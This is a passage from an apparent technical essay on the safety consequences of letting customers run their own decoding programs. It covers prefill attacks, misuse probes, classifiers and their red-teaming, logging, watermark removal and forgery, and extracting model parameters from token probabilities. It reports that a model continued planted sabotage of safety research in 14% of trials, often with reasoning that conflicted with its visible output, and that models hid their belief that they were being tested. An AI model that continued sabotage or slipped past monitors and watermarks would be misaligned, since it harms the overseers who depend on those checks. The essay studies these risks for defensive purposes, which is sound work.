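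*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of training with standard direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It measures how strongly each method suppressed the first 128 tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Total suppression was about three times as strong with the staged method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. The models trained with the staged method also withstood prefill better.

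The lower of those two figures shows that the standard method still had some effect far into the answer, though a weaker one. An unsafe token can lose probability because the model shifts towards other ways of continuing the answer, or because a refusal takes most of the probability. Averages of this kind don't separate the two, so they are better evidence about a customer who supplies an opening than about one who controls every step. A model that never learned the dangerous material would have none to reveal to either customer, but that depends on its training data rather than on teaching it to refuse.

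### Prefill in recent system cards

Developers of leading models publish system cards, which report the tests they ran before release, and a few of these tests involve prefill. The most detailed results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran most of its behavioural tests on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

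In its summary, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 "somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models to prefill attacks". In the detailed comparison, Mythos 5 scored worse than Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, but about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These scores come from an automated audit. An investigator model probed the model under test in about 2,900 sessions, and another model rated the tested model's behaviour from 1 to 10. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores partly reflect its choice of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models.

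The audit's published score is for full-turn prefill, in which the investigator puts complete harmful answers into the conversation as if the model had written them, and the model then writes a new turn. In partial-turn prefill, the model has to finish an answer that breaks off in the middle. Anthropic describes this as the more powerful technique and has not generally offered it to outside users since Claude Opus 4.6. A decoding program would let a customer use partial-turn prefill and intervene again at any later token. The audit therefore ranks models under much milder pressure than such a program could apply.

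Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported something similar in a smaller model. Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall but was more susceptible to prefill, though the absolute rate remained low. Resistance to prefill therefore doesn't seem to improve automatically with general safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reported less misaligned behaviour overall in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5, but given the Sonnet 5 result, we can't infer from this that the weakness to prefill has gone.

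### Can a model catch itself?

The few-tokens finding comes from models that began answering immediately. A counterargument is that many current models write out their reasoning first. While reasoning, a model might recognize that the request is harmful, or that its output contains tokens it would not have chosen, and stop.

The most direct test, reported in the June card, comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute put a pre-release version of Mythos 5 in the role of a research assistant at an AI company. It gave the model a record of earlier actions, supposedly its own, that sabotaged safety research, and checked whether it would continue. The institute ran the same test on three other Claude models, with all four reasoning at a very high effort setting. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, Mythos Preview in 2%, and Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8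 in 1% each.

Three of the four models almost never went along with a bad start, and Mythos 5 actively continued in only 14% of cases, which is far from how Llama 2 behaved. But Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research when the institute left out the planted record, so the record alone raised the rate from zero to 14%. All four models reasoned at length, so reasoning can't explain the difference between a rate of 1% and one of 14%.

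In 69% of the cases where Mythos 5 continued the sabotage and the planted record included reasoning, the institute found that the model's reasoning conflicted with its visible output. The figure was 68% for Mythos Preview and zero for Opus 4.8.

The institute cautions against generalizing too far from its results. The test concerns sabotage by an assistant, not a customer's request for dangerous information. The models may never encounter such planted actions in real use. They could also tell the test from real use when asked, although Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in only 1.3% of cases. Anthropic saw the same readiness to continue planted misbehaviour in its own tests and judged it neither entirely new nor actively dangerous.

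A model's reasoning is also made of tokens, so in a system like Pie, the customer's program would pick those too. A provider could use its own sampler for the reasoning and give the customer control only once the answer begins. The model would then reach its own conclusion, which would make a refusal more likely, but the program would still pick the answer's tokens. The institute's test doesn't cover this situation, because the model in that test could reason and reply freely after the planted record.

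The other half of the counterargument, that a model might notice its own odd output, has some experimental support. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes experiments with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes for each token). The probes could separate harmful from harmless answers, and did so more clearly as the answers went on. So when a model is well into a harmful answer, its hidden states contain information that the answer is harmful, whoever started it.

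That information was overwhelmingly concentrated at a special marker the researchers inserted partway through the answer, one that normally opens the assistant's turn. The signal was much weaker at the last ordinary token of the text. In normal generation, no such marker appears in the middle of a turn, which may help explain how a model can hold a usable signal of harm and still write the next sentence of a harmful answer.

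This is fairly encouraging for a provider, which could insert the marker in a side calculation and read the signal there without changing the customer's text. The KV cache already holds the results for everything before the marker, so each check should take about as much compute as generating another token or so. The check wouldn't depend on which tokens the customer's program selected, or on whether the model refused in words. But the provider would have to run it outside the program, since a customer intent on misuse has no reason to request it.

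## Output filters and monitoring

A provider can check for misuse in five places: the incoming prompt, the model's internal activity, the stream of tokens, the finished response, and the logs that people or software read afterwards. In ordinary serving, these checks overlap considerably because the customer receives the text the engine produced. A filter on the response covers everything the model wrote, apart from any reasoning the provider withholds.

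A decoding program sits between the model and the customer, so the text the customer receives can differ from the text the model produced. In Pie, the customer receives whatever the program passes to a function called *send*. Suppose a shop's program has the model label a thousand product reviews as positive or negative, then reports that 83% are positive. This is a sensible way to do the job, but a filter on the response can check only that figure, not the thousand labels the model wrote.

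Measurements of Pie give a rough idea of how much text goes through the model but never reaches the customer. Gim and colleagues counted the calls that programs made to the model's side of the system per output token. Plain text completion took about 1.6 calls and beam search about 17. Beam search keeps only the best of its candidate texts, and only that text's tokens count as output. The difference in calls probably overstates the amount of discarded text, because some calls only allocate, copy or free memory. Gim and colleagues give the number of candidates as three in one place and five in another. With three, about two thirds of the tokens that went through the model would belong to discarded texts, and with five, about four fifths.

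A provider that wants to check everything the model does therefore has to check on the model's side of the program.

### The incoming prompt

A prompt filter can reject a request before the model answers, so it can work regardless of who picks the tokens. However, the text it checks must be the same text the model will work from.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has since used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model read the prompt.

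Long prompts were the main difficulty. A probe scores every token, and those scores must be combined into one verdict. The simplest probe averages them, so the harmless tokens in a long prompt outweigh a short harmful request. This probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares this design with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier.

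| Harmful prompts missed | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, and Flash wrongly flagged 0.3%. When the probe handled most prompts and only the 8% it was least sure about went to Flash, the error rate was lower than with either alone, although the margins of error are wide. Disguised attacks remain a serious weakness. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

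It's less clear what counts as the prompt when a decoding program can add text at any time, whether from a customer's message, a web page or another program. The provider would have to check text whenever it enters the model, and a probe uses little enough compute to do that.

### The model's internal activity

In its simplest form a probe is a weighted sum. Write $h_t$ for the hidden state at token $t$, and $w$ and $b$ for numbers that training sets. The estimated probability of harm is then

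$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_t + b)}}$$

The formula does not depend on who chose the token, so the model's hidden states are the most promising place for a check when customers control decoding. The check still assumes that these states resemble those in the probe's training data.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model that scores every token of the request and answer. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a running memory from one token to the next, so each score also reflects earlier tokens. To train it, the researchers split long agent sessions into passages and had a language model label over a million of them as harmful or harmless.

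With its thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that read the text instead, caught 72.7%. With a stricter limit of 1%, the probe caught 65.0%. A 5% false alarm rate would be too high for a product, but the harmless sessions in this test were difficult. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

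Some of the sessions came from other models. Alfano and colleagues ran the recorded text through Beam to get Beam's hidden states, so the probe was trained partly on text that Beam's sampler hadn't picked. This is encouraging for a provider whose customers pick the tokens, although the published results don't separate those sessions from the rest. The probe also works at ordinary tokens, whereas in the *Any-Depth Alignment* experiments the signal was by far the clearest at a specially inserted marker. A probe with a memory and enough training data may not need the marker.

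Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks by an automated red-teaming agent (software that searches for ways past a model's safeguards). If every attack the probe flagged counts as blocked, the agent's success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The agent got no feedback from the probe, so it couldn't adapt to it. The probe flagged most of these attacks before the answer began, so the replay is better evidence about harmful requests than about harmful answers. In the main test, the probe caught 92.4% of harmful passages in the model's own answers and actions at the looser setting and 62.3% at the stricter one.

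Decoding programs would make such a probe harder to run. The probe has separate thresholds for requests and answers, because harmless requests and harmless answers get different scores. An ordinary engine distinguishes the two, but in Pie both reach the model through the same function, so the provider would need its own way to label them or a single, cruder threshold. The probe's running memory is also designed for one continuous text. A Pie program can copy and rearrange cached text, so the provider would have to store the probe's memory with each stretch of cache and copy the two together. The provider would also need a rule for earlier text that the program has masked.

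A probe produces a score but no explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns a hidden state into readable text. One copy of the model writes a description, a second copy tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone, and both are trained to make the reconstruction match the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Writing each description requires running a full model, so the method suits selected cases better than every token of every request.

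Anthropic's interpretability team sees a more urgent need for monitors that read a model's internal activity directly (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more of what the model is doing. Anthropic's main concern here is misbehaviour by the model itself, but a provider that logged every token a customer's program handled would face the same limit.

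### The token stream

A stream filter reads tokens as the engine produces them and can stop an answer partway. It relies on the engine producing one stream and the customer reading that stream.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, in which one classifier reads the prompt and a second reads the answer as it streams. Both are trained on synthetic data that follows a written "constitution" setting out which content is harmful and which is allowed, so Anthropic can generate new data when the rules change. This version increased computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its use.

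In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the second classifier could miss harmful answers that look harmless on their own, because it read answers without their prompts. They replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the prompt. It had a lower rate of serious failures but used 50% more compute. They then reduced the compute by putting a lighter filter in front, first a small classifier and later a probe.

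| System | Computing cost | Serious failures | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate in the first row differs from 0.38% because the row shows Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

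In the final system, a probe scores every exchange from the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Over a month of production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

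The savings are better established than the gain in robustness. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, but a single failure is not enough to estimate a rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval for a count of one extends to about 5.6, or 0.028 failures per thousand attempts, which is higher than the 0.019 measured for the older design. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also got the system in the third row to answer all the target questions, though they needed automated tools and a lot of work.

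The red-teamers attacked models that Anthropic served in the ordinary way, so the results don't show how the classifiers would perform if customers controlled decoding. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers from April to September 2026. Anthropic reports that it met its goal of matching or exceeding what all the bounty participants could find together. A provider could use a similar system, with control over tokens added to its tools, to test a programmable service before offering it.

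A Pie program may generate several candidate texts at once, and a stream filter would have to follow each of them. With a text classifier, checking a beam search with five candidates would take roughly five times as much computation as checking one answer. Probes avoid most of this computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, roughly 21,000 times fewer than the 8 billion or so needed by a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

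Once a provider detects harmful text, it also has to block its release. In the tests of the Beam probe, the client held back each token until its score arrived. With SGLang and 64 simultaneous users, this reduced throughput by 4.8% when the probe shared the model's GPUs and by 0.6% when it had its own GPU. Sharing also raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

Pie's control layer handles all outgoing messages and web requests, so a provider could put a similar gate there. The gate would hold a program's message until the probe had scored everything the program had run through the model. This could work better than in a chat, because if a program sends only a finished result, the provider would have all the scores before anything leaves the server. In 795 of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, the Beam probe's first alert came after the first harmful passage, which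 a service that streams its answers would already have released.

Stopping a program midway would be disruptive, but customers already deal with something similar when a model refuses partway through a response. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) distinguish these refusals from those that arrive before any output, and the company charges for the ones that arrive partway through.

### The finished response

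A response filter checks the text the customer is about to receive, on the assumption that this text shows what the model did. With a decoding program, that assumption can be wrong. The response may leave out nearly all of the text the model generated, or include text the model never wrote, such as a passage from a web page the program fetched.

The filter is still useful because harmful material from a web page could reach the customer without passing through the model, and no check on the model's side would catch it. But when a response passes the filter, the provider learns only that the response is acceptable. In ordinary serving, it would also learn something about the rest of what the model wrote.

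### Logs and accounts

Filters have to classify an exchange within moments. Monitoring can take longer and compare many exchanges, which helps when no single one looks harmful. OpenAI's November 2026 overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate layers.

A provider can organise monitoring in layers, as OpenAI does for its own internal traffic. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a response by people. The system looks for misaligned models and unauthorised actions by agents, but the same order would suit a search for misuse by customers, since each layer can be slower and more expensive than the one before.

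Log review works regardless of who controls decoding, provided the logs record what happened on the model's side. The logs also need to be kept long enough to review and be traceable to whoever made the requests. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest public models. Customers can't use either under a zero-retention agreement unless Anthropic expressly authorises it.

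Tracing a request to a person is harder when a company resells access or runs a platform, because thousands of people may share one account. On October 20, 2026, Anthropic launched user profiles that let these companies indicate which end customer each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer instead of the whole organisation. The next day it added fields that show the company whether one of its customers is restricted or banned. Platforms therefore have a good reason to identify their users, because they otherwise risk losing access for everyone, but the system relies on them to do so accurately.

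A Pie program can receive messages while it runs and exchange them with other programs, so one run could serve several people. A profile attached only when the program starts wouldn't show whose message led to a particular answer, so the provider would also have to attach one to each incoming message.

### What a provider would have to log

For an ordinary request, the prompt, the settings and the answer are nearly enough to reconstruct what the model did. An investigator can run the same text through the model again and inspect the hidden states. For a Pie program, the text alone is not enough, because the model's calculation also depends on which parts of the cache the program kept, copied, masked or imported from elsewhere. A useful log would contain:

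- the program itself and the arguments it started with
- every token the program fed to the model, with its position
- each change to the cache, including imports from other programs
- every message and web request, in both directions
- the probe's scores

Most of these records take little space. A token's ID, its position, the probability the model gave it and a probe score fit into about a dozen bytes, so a million tokens would need around 12 megabytes. The recorded probability would help an investigator distinguish the model's likely choices from the program's interventions. Gim and colleagues' sample programs compile to between 96 kilobytes and 6.7 megabytes, and the provider would have to store each one only once. Pie's control layer would be a convenient place to collect the records, since the overhead of calls it handles itself stays below 30 microseconds even with 896 programs running.

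Saving everything the model computed would take far more storage. The 256 most likely tokens and their probabilities would take up about 1.5 gigabytes per million tokens. Beam's hidden state at a single layer has 5,120 numbers per token, or about 10 gigabytes per million tokens at two bytes each. It would be more practical to score the hidden states as they appear, discard them, and recompute them from the log if investigators need them.

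The loss of privacy from logging may be harder to accept than the cost of storage. An ordinary log holds a customer's requests and the responses. A log of a decoding program would also hold drafts the customer never saw, documents the program retrieved, replies from private web services and messages between programs. Some of that material would concern people who have no dealings with the provider. The program's code may be a trade secret. If programs share cached text, the record of one customer's run may also include another customer's text.

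A provider could keep scores for every run but full text only for suspicious ones. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues measured, the system would send about 55,000 of every million exchanges to the second stage and flag about 500, so the provider could delete the text of roughly 94% of exchanges almost at once. But investigators couldn't go back to the deleted text when they learned of a new kind of misuse, and they would struggle to spot a pattern made up of exchanges that each looked harmless.

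Keeping everything for a fixed period, as Anthropic does with its strongest models, preserves that option but exposes every customer's data for the whole period. A hospital or law firm might reasonably refuse. The provider could then offer it grammars or a fixed set of logits processors, which let the provider's own engine keep running the decoding loop and need much less logging. Full decoding programs could be reserved for customers who accept the longer retention.

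## Text watermarks that depend on sampling

Filters and logs cover text only while it is on the provider's servers. Once someone has pasted it into an essay or a news site, a reader has only the text itself to judge whether a model wrote it. A watermark adds some evidence to the text. The provider's sampler makes its random choices by a secret rule, and a detector that has the secret can later test whether a text follows the rule more closely than chance would explain. If a customer's program makes those choices instead, the rule isn't applied and the text carries no watermark.

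### The green-list scheme

The easiest scheme to work through is the one John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023. Several others exist, and the watermarks in Claude and Google's Gemini work somewhat differently.

Before generating each token, the software seeds a random number generator with a secret key and the previous token, then uses it to split the vocabulary into a green list of favoured tokens and a red list of the rest. The same key and previous token always give the same split, so a detector can reconstruct it later. The software then adds a fixed number to the logit of every green token, in effect applying a logit bias to a list that changes at every step, and samples as usual.

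In the breakfast example, "toast" had a probability of 0.67, "eggs" 0.24 and "soup" 0.09. Suppose "eggs" is the only green token of the three and the bias is 2. "Eggs" then rises to 0.71 and "toast" drops to 0.26. After a different word, "toast" might be green instead, so a reader is unlikely to notice a preference for either.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists for each position in the text and counts the green tokens. Write $s$ for that count, $T$ for the number of tokens and $g$ for the share of green tokens that chance would produce. The test statistic is

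$$z = \frac{s - gT}{\sqrt{T g (1-g)}}$$

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. With 200 tokens and a $g$ of 0.5, chance would produce about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. A text with 130 has a z of about 4.2, a score that roughly one in 75,000 unmarked texts would reach. If the same model writes with an ordinary sampler, the count is about 100 and z is about zero.

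Length makes a large difference. The table keeps the share of green tokens at 65% and changes only the length.

| Tokens | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| 800 | 520 | 8.5 |

(The formula treats tokens as independent, so a detector has to discount repeated phrases.)

The scheme also needs positions where more than one token has a realistic chance of being picked. Suppose one token's logit is 10 above the next highest, which makes it about 22,000 times as likely as the second token. Adding a bias of 2 to the second token's logit reduces that ratio to about 3,000. The sampler will still pick the leading token almost every time, whether it is green or red, so that position gives the detector almost no evidence.

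### SynthID and Claude's watermark

Unlike the green-list scheme, which alters the model's probabilities, a second family of watermarks leaves them the same on average and changes only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) traces this family to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, belongs to this family, and Claude's watermark is a version of it.

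SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. The sampler draws several candidates using the model's own probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens determine each candidate's score, and higher scores win. The full method has many rounds, but one round with two candidates shows how it works. Suppose the key gives "toast" a score of 1 and the other two words 0. "Toast", which has a probability of 0.665 before rounding, wins if either draw produces it, a chance of 1 − 0.335², or 0.89. With the scores reversed, it wins only if both draws produce it, a chance of 0.665², or 0.44. The two chances average 0.665, the model's own probability. The finished text still contains more high-scoring words than chance would produce, and the detector looks for that surplus.

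The available evidence suggests that readers don't notice these watermarks. Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports the same result from internal tests of Claude but gives no figures.

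Anthropic and Google use related methods but different keys, so a detector for Claude's text can't recognise Gemini's. Claude's mark contains nothing about the user or their organisation, so it can't help a provider trace misuse to an account. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* points out that Anthropic hasn't published its scoring thresholds, so outsiders can't easily judge how reliable the detector is.

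### Short, edited and proofread text

Watermarks have limits even when the provider's sampler picks every token. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) puts the minimum length for even basic reliability at 200 tokens. Factual passages and computer code carry a weaker watermark than loose prose because the exact word often matters. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where "Mathematica" is the only correct next word.

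If someone asks Claude to correct only the grammar of an essay, the watermark can exist only in the corrections, which leaves very little to detect. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout because Claude picks every word, even though the ideas are someone else's. A detected watermark is therefore evidence that Claude processed the text, but much weaker evidence of who wrote it.

Light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but replacing every word will. Raschka notes that an editor who doesn't know which positions carry the mark has to change many of them, which could make the text worse. But United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* describes work from ETH Zurich in which outsiders removed watermarks from machine-written text and forged them onto human writing. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, for less than $50, against schemes that experts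 had considered secure. The forgeries are arguably more worrying than the removals, because a false mark could get an innocent student accused of cheating.

### When the customer controls sampling

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* already documents a mild case of customers' settings interfering with the watermark. Text from six older models may not reliably carry it if the customer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. The six are Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6. Some newer models, such as Opus 4.7 and 4.8, reject non-default values.

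Anthropic doesn't explain the exception. A low temperature would weaken any watermark that depends on sampling, because it makes the choice of words less random. At a temperature of 0.5, "toast" has a probability of 0.87, and greedy decoding involves no random choice. But a high temperature should have the opposite effect, so the exception may have more to do with how the software for those models handles unusual settings.

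Controls that insert or force tokens reduce the number of choices the sampler makes. When Microsoft Research's prototype generated a numbered list of vehicles, the sampler picked 16 tokens and the script supplied 37. If a green-list watermark had been running, and 65% of the sampled tokens and half of the supplied tokens were green, the list would have had about 29 green tokens out of 53, giving a z-score of only 0.7.

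In a 200-token text, a program might pick half the tokens and leave the other half to the provider's sampler. The expected number of green tokens then falls from 130 to 115, and z falls from 4.2 to 2.1. With the same split, the text would have to be 800 tokens long for z to reach 4.2 again. If the program picks every token without using the key, the expected z is zero at any length.

A program in Pie picks every token, so its output has no provider watermark unless someone adds one. Customers can produce unmarked text without trying to hide anything. Beam search, for example, makes no random draw, so a watermark like SynthID has no randomness to replace. A sampling loop that uses an ordinary random number generator also produces unmarked text.

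How much a missing watermark matters depends on what the program does. If the program prints a poem that the customer supplied, the missing watermark correctly indicates that the model didn't write it. If the program draws each token from the model's probabilities using its own random numbers, the text reads like the model's usual output, but the detector finds no watermark.

The sample watermark that Gim and colleagues wrote for Pie is itself a customer program, so each customer can run it, alter it or leave it out. If the program contained the provider's secret key, the customer could read the key and put the provider's mark on text that the model never produced. Customers could use their own keys, but then only they, or people they trusted with the key, could check for the mark. That would let a newspaper recognise its own machine-written drafts, but it wouldn't help a stranger who comes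 across the text.

A provider could let the customer's program adjust the token probabilities but use its own sampler, with the watermark key, to choose each token. Logits processors in vLLM and SGLang already run before the engine's sampler, so they fit this arrangement fairly well. The watermark would survive only where the program left more than one plausible token.

Alternatively, the provider could add the watermark to the probabilities before the program receives them. Programs that sample in the usual way would then produce watermarked text without any effort by the customer. But customers who need the model's true probabilities would get distorted ones, and seeing the distortion directly would presumably make the watermark easier to forge.

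The provider could also run its own detector on long passages as they leave the server. A missing mark would be a reason to examine the program more closely, but not proof of evasion, since code and factual text often have a weak mark anyway.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty began on August 2, 2026, and systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the European Commission. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

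The code of practice is voluntary. According to the European Commission, companies that sign it can use its measures to show that they comply, while others have to show the authorities that their own methods are adequate. Independent experts drafted the code, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the section for providers. A company could sign without already having a text watermark. Before the December deadline, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* described OpenAI's watermarking as mainly for images and audio.

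For images, audio and video, the code generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which signatories must apply to text of more than 200 tokens. They can add it during generation or afterwards. They must also provide a detector, generally free of charge, but they may restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts because its results could mislead people. Keeping a log of outputs can supplement the watermark but can't replace it.

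Some likely uses of decoding programs don't need a mark. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 exempt source code, very short outputs, messages that only machines will read, and an agent's intermediate reasoning from the marking duty. A program that labels a thousand reviews and reports one percentage would probably have nothing to mark, but a program that writes news articles would have to mark them.

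The code's section for providers doesn't mention sampling settings or decoding that customers control. The guidelines' explanation of what counts as an adequate marking method doesn't settle the matter either. It is therefore unclear whether a provider breaches Article 50(2) when a customer's program produces unmarked text.

The duty falls on whoever counts as the provider of the AI system, while companies that supply only a model can join the code voluntarily. A host that runs a customer's program on its own servers does more than supply a model, and Anthropic signed the code as a provider of both models and systems. A host might still argue that the program and the model together make up a new system, for which the customer is responsible. Anthropic tells businesses that build products on Claude to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires of them.

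A host could also argue that marking isn't technically feasible once the customer's program chooses the tokens. The guidelines give this some support, since feasibility under them depends on "the specific technical architecture and operational environment concerned". But the host chose that architecture, and it could keep control of the final sampling step or add a watermark after generation. Adding one afterwards would change some of the customer's words, which might be acceptable in an article but not in a quotation or a contract.

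The code also requires signatories to test their marks under conditions that represent real use, so testing only with the default sampler would be hard to defend if many customers ran their own decoding. It also bars signatories from offering tools "whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings". This ban probably doesn't cover a general decoding interface, which has many other purposes, but a host that advertised unmarked text as a benefit would find it much harder to argue that the ban doesn't apply.

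## What token probabilities reveal about a model

A decoding program needs the model's probabilities to choose a token, but a customer could also use them to recover some of the model's parameters (extraction) or to copy its behaviour (distillation). Researchers extracted some parameters from commercial models in 2024, but distillation is probably the larger risk to a provider's business.

### Why probabilities depend so closely on the parameters

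The last step of the model's calculation turns a hidden state into logits. Write $h$ for that final hidden state, a list of $d$ numbers, and $W$ for the final layer, a table of parameters with one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The logits are then

$$z = Wh$$

Each token's logit is a weighted sum of the $d$ numbers in $h$, and the token's row in $W$ holds the weights. The model's width, $d$, is much smaller than its vocabulary. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits.

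A model with four tokens and a width of two shows what follows from this. Suppose its rows are (1, 0) for "toast", (0, 1) for "eggs", (1, 1) for "soup" and (1, −1) for "tea". The logit of "soup" is then always the sum of the logits of "toast" and "eggs", and the logit of "tea" is always their difference. Three prompts might give these results:

| Hidden state | toast | eggs | soup | tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
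| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The third row of logits is half the first row minus half the second. Every later answer will also be some mixture of the first two, because the lists vary in only two independent directions. Somebody who saw the logits but not the hidden states could count those directions and conclude that the model's width is two. (With logprobs, subtracting each row's average removes the unknown constant.)

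The same person could also write down a final layer that reproduces every answer, but couldn't tell whether it was the original. Doubling the first number in every row of $W$ and halving the first number in every hidden state leaves the logits unchanged. More generally, for any invertible table $G$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns,

$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

so the logits reveal the final layer only up to a transformation of this kind.

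In real models, rounding errors make the lists vary slightly in every direction, but the variation drops sharply once the number of directions reaches the model's width. In Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop comes after 2,047 directions.

A full list of probabilities also reveals much about the text the model is reading. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the list encodes the final hidden state up to a linear transformation. Researchers have used such lists to reconstruct hidden prompts, so giving customers the full list could expose a system prompt that an operator wants to keep secret. A customer who can read every probability also has nearly the same information as a misuse probe on the final hidden state, so a provider's probe would be harder to study from outside if it were on an earlier layer.

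### The 2024 extraction results

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that this property exposed commercial models. They first tested the method on six open models, where they could compare their results with the true values. For five of the models, their estimate of the width was within one of the true value. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, they estimated 757. They found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

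They then tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. The APIs at the time returned logprobs for only a few tokens, but customers could use logit bias to influence which tokens those were. With repeated queries, they could learn the logits of the whole vocabulary.

| Model | Width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
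| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the team not to publish the last two. The team recovered the final layers of ada and babbage almost exactly, up to the unavoidable transformation. They chose not to recover the other three models' final layers, to keep those parameters secure.

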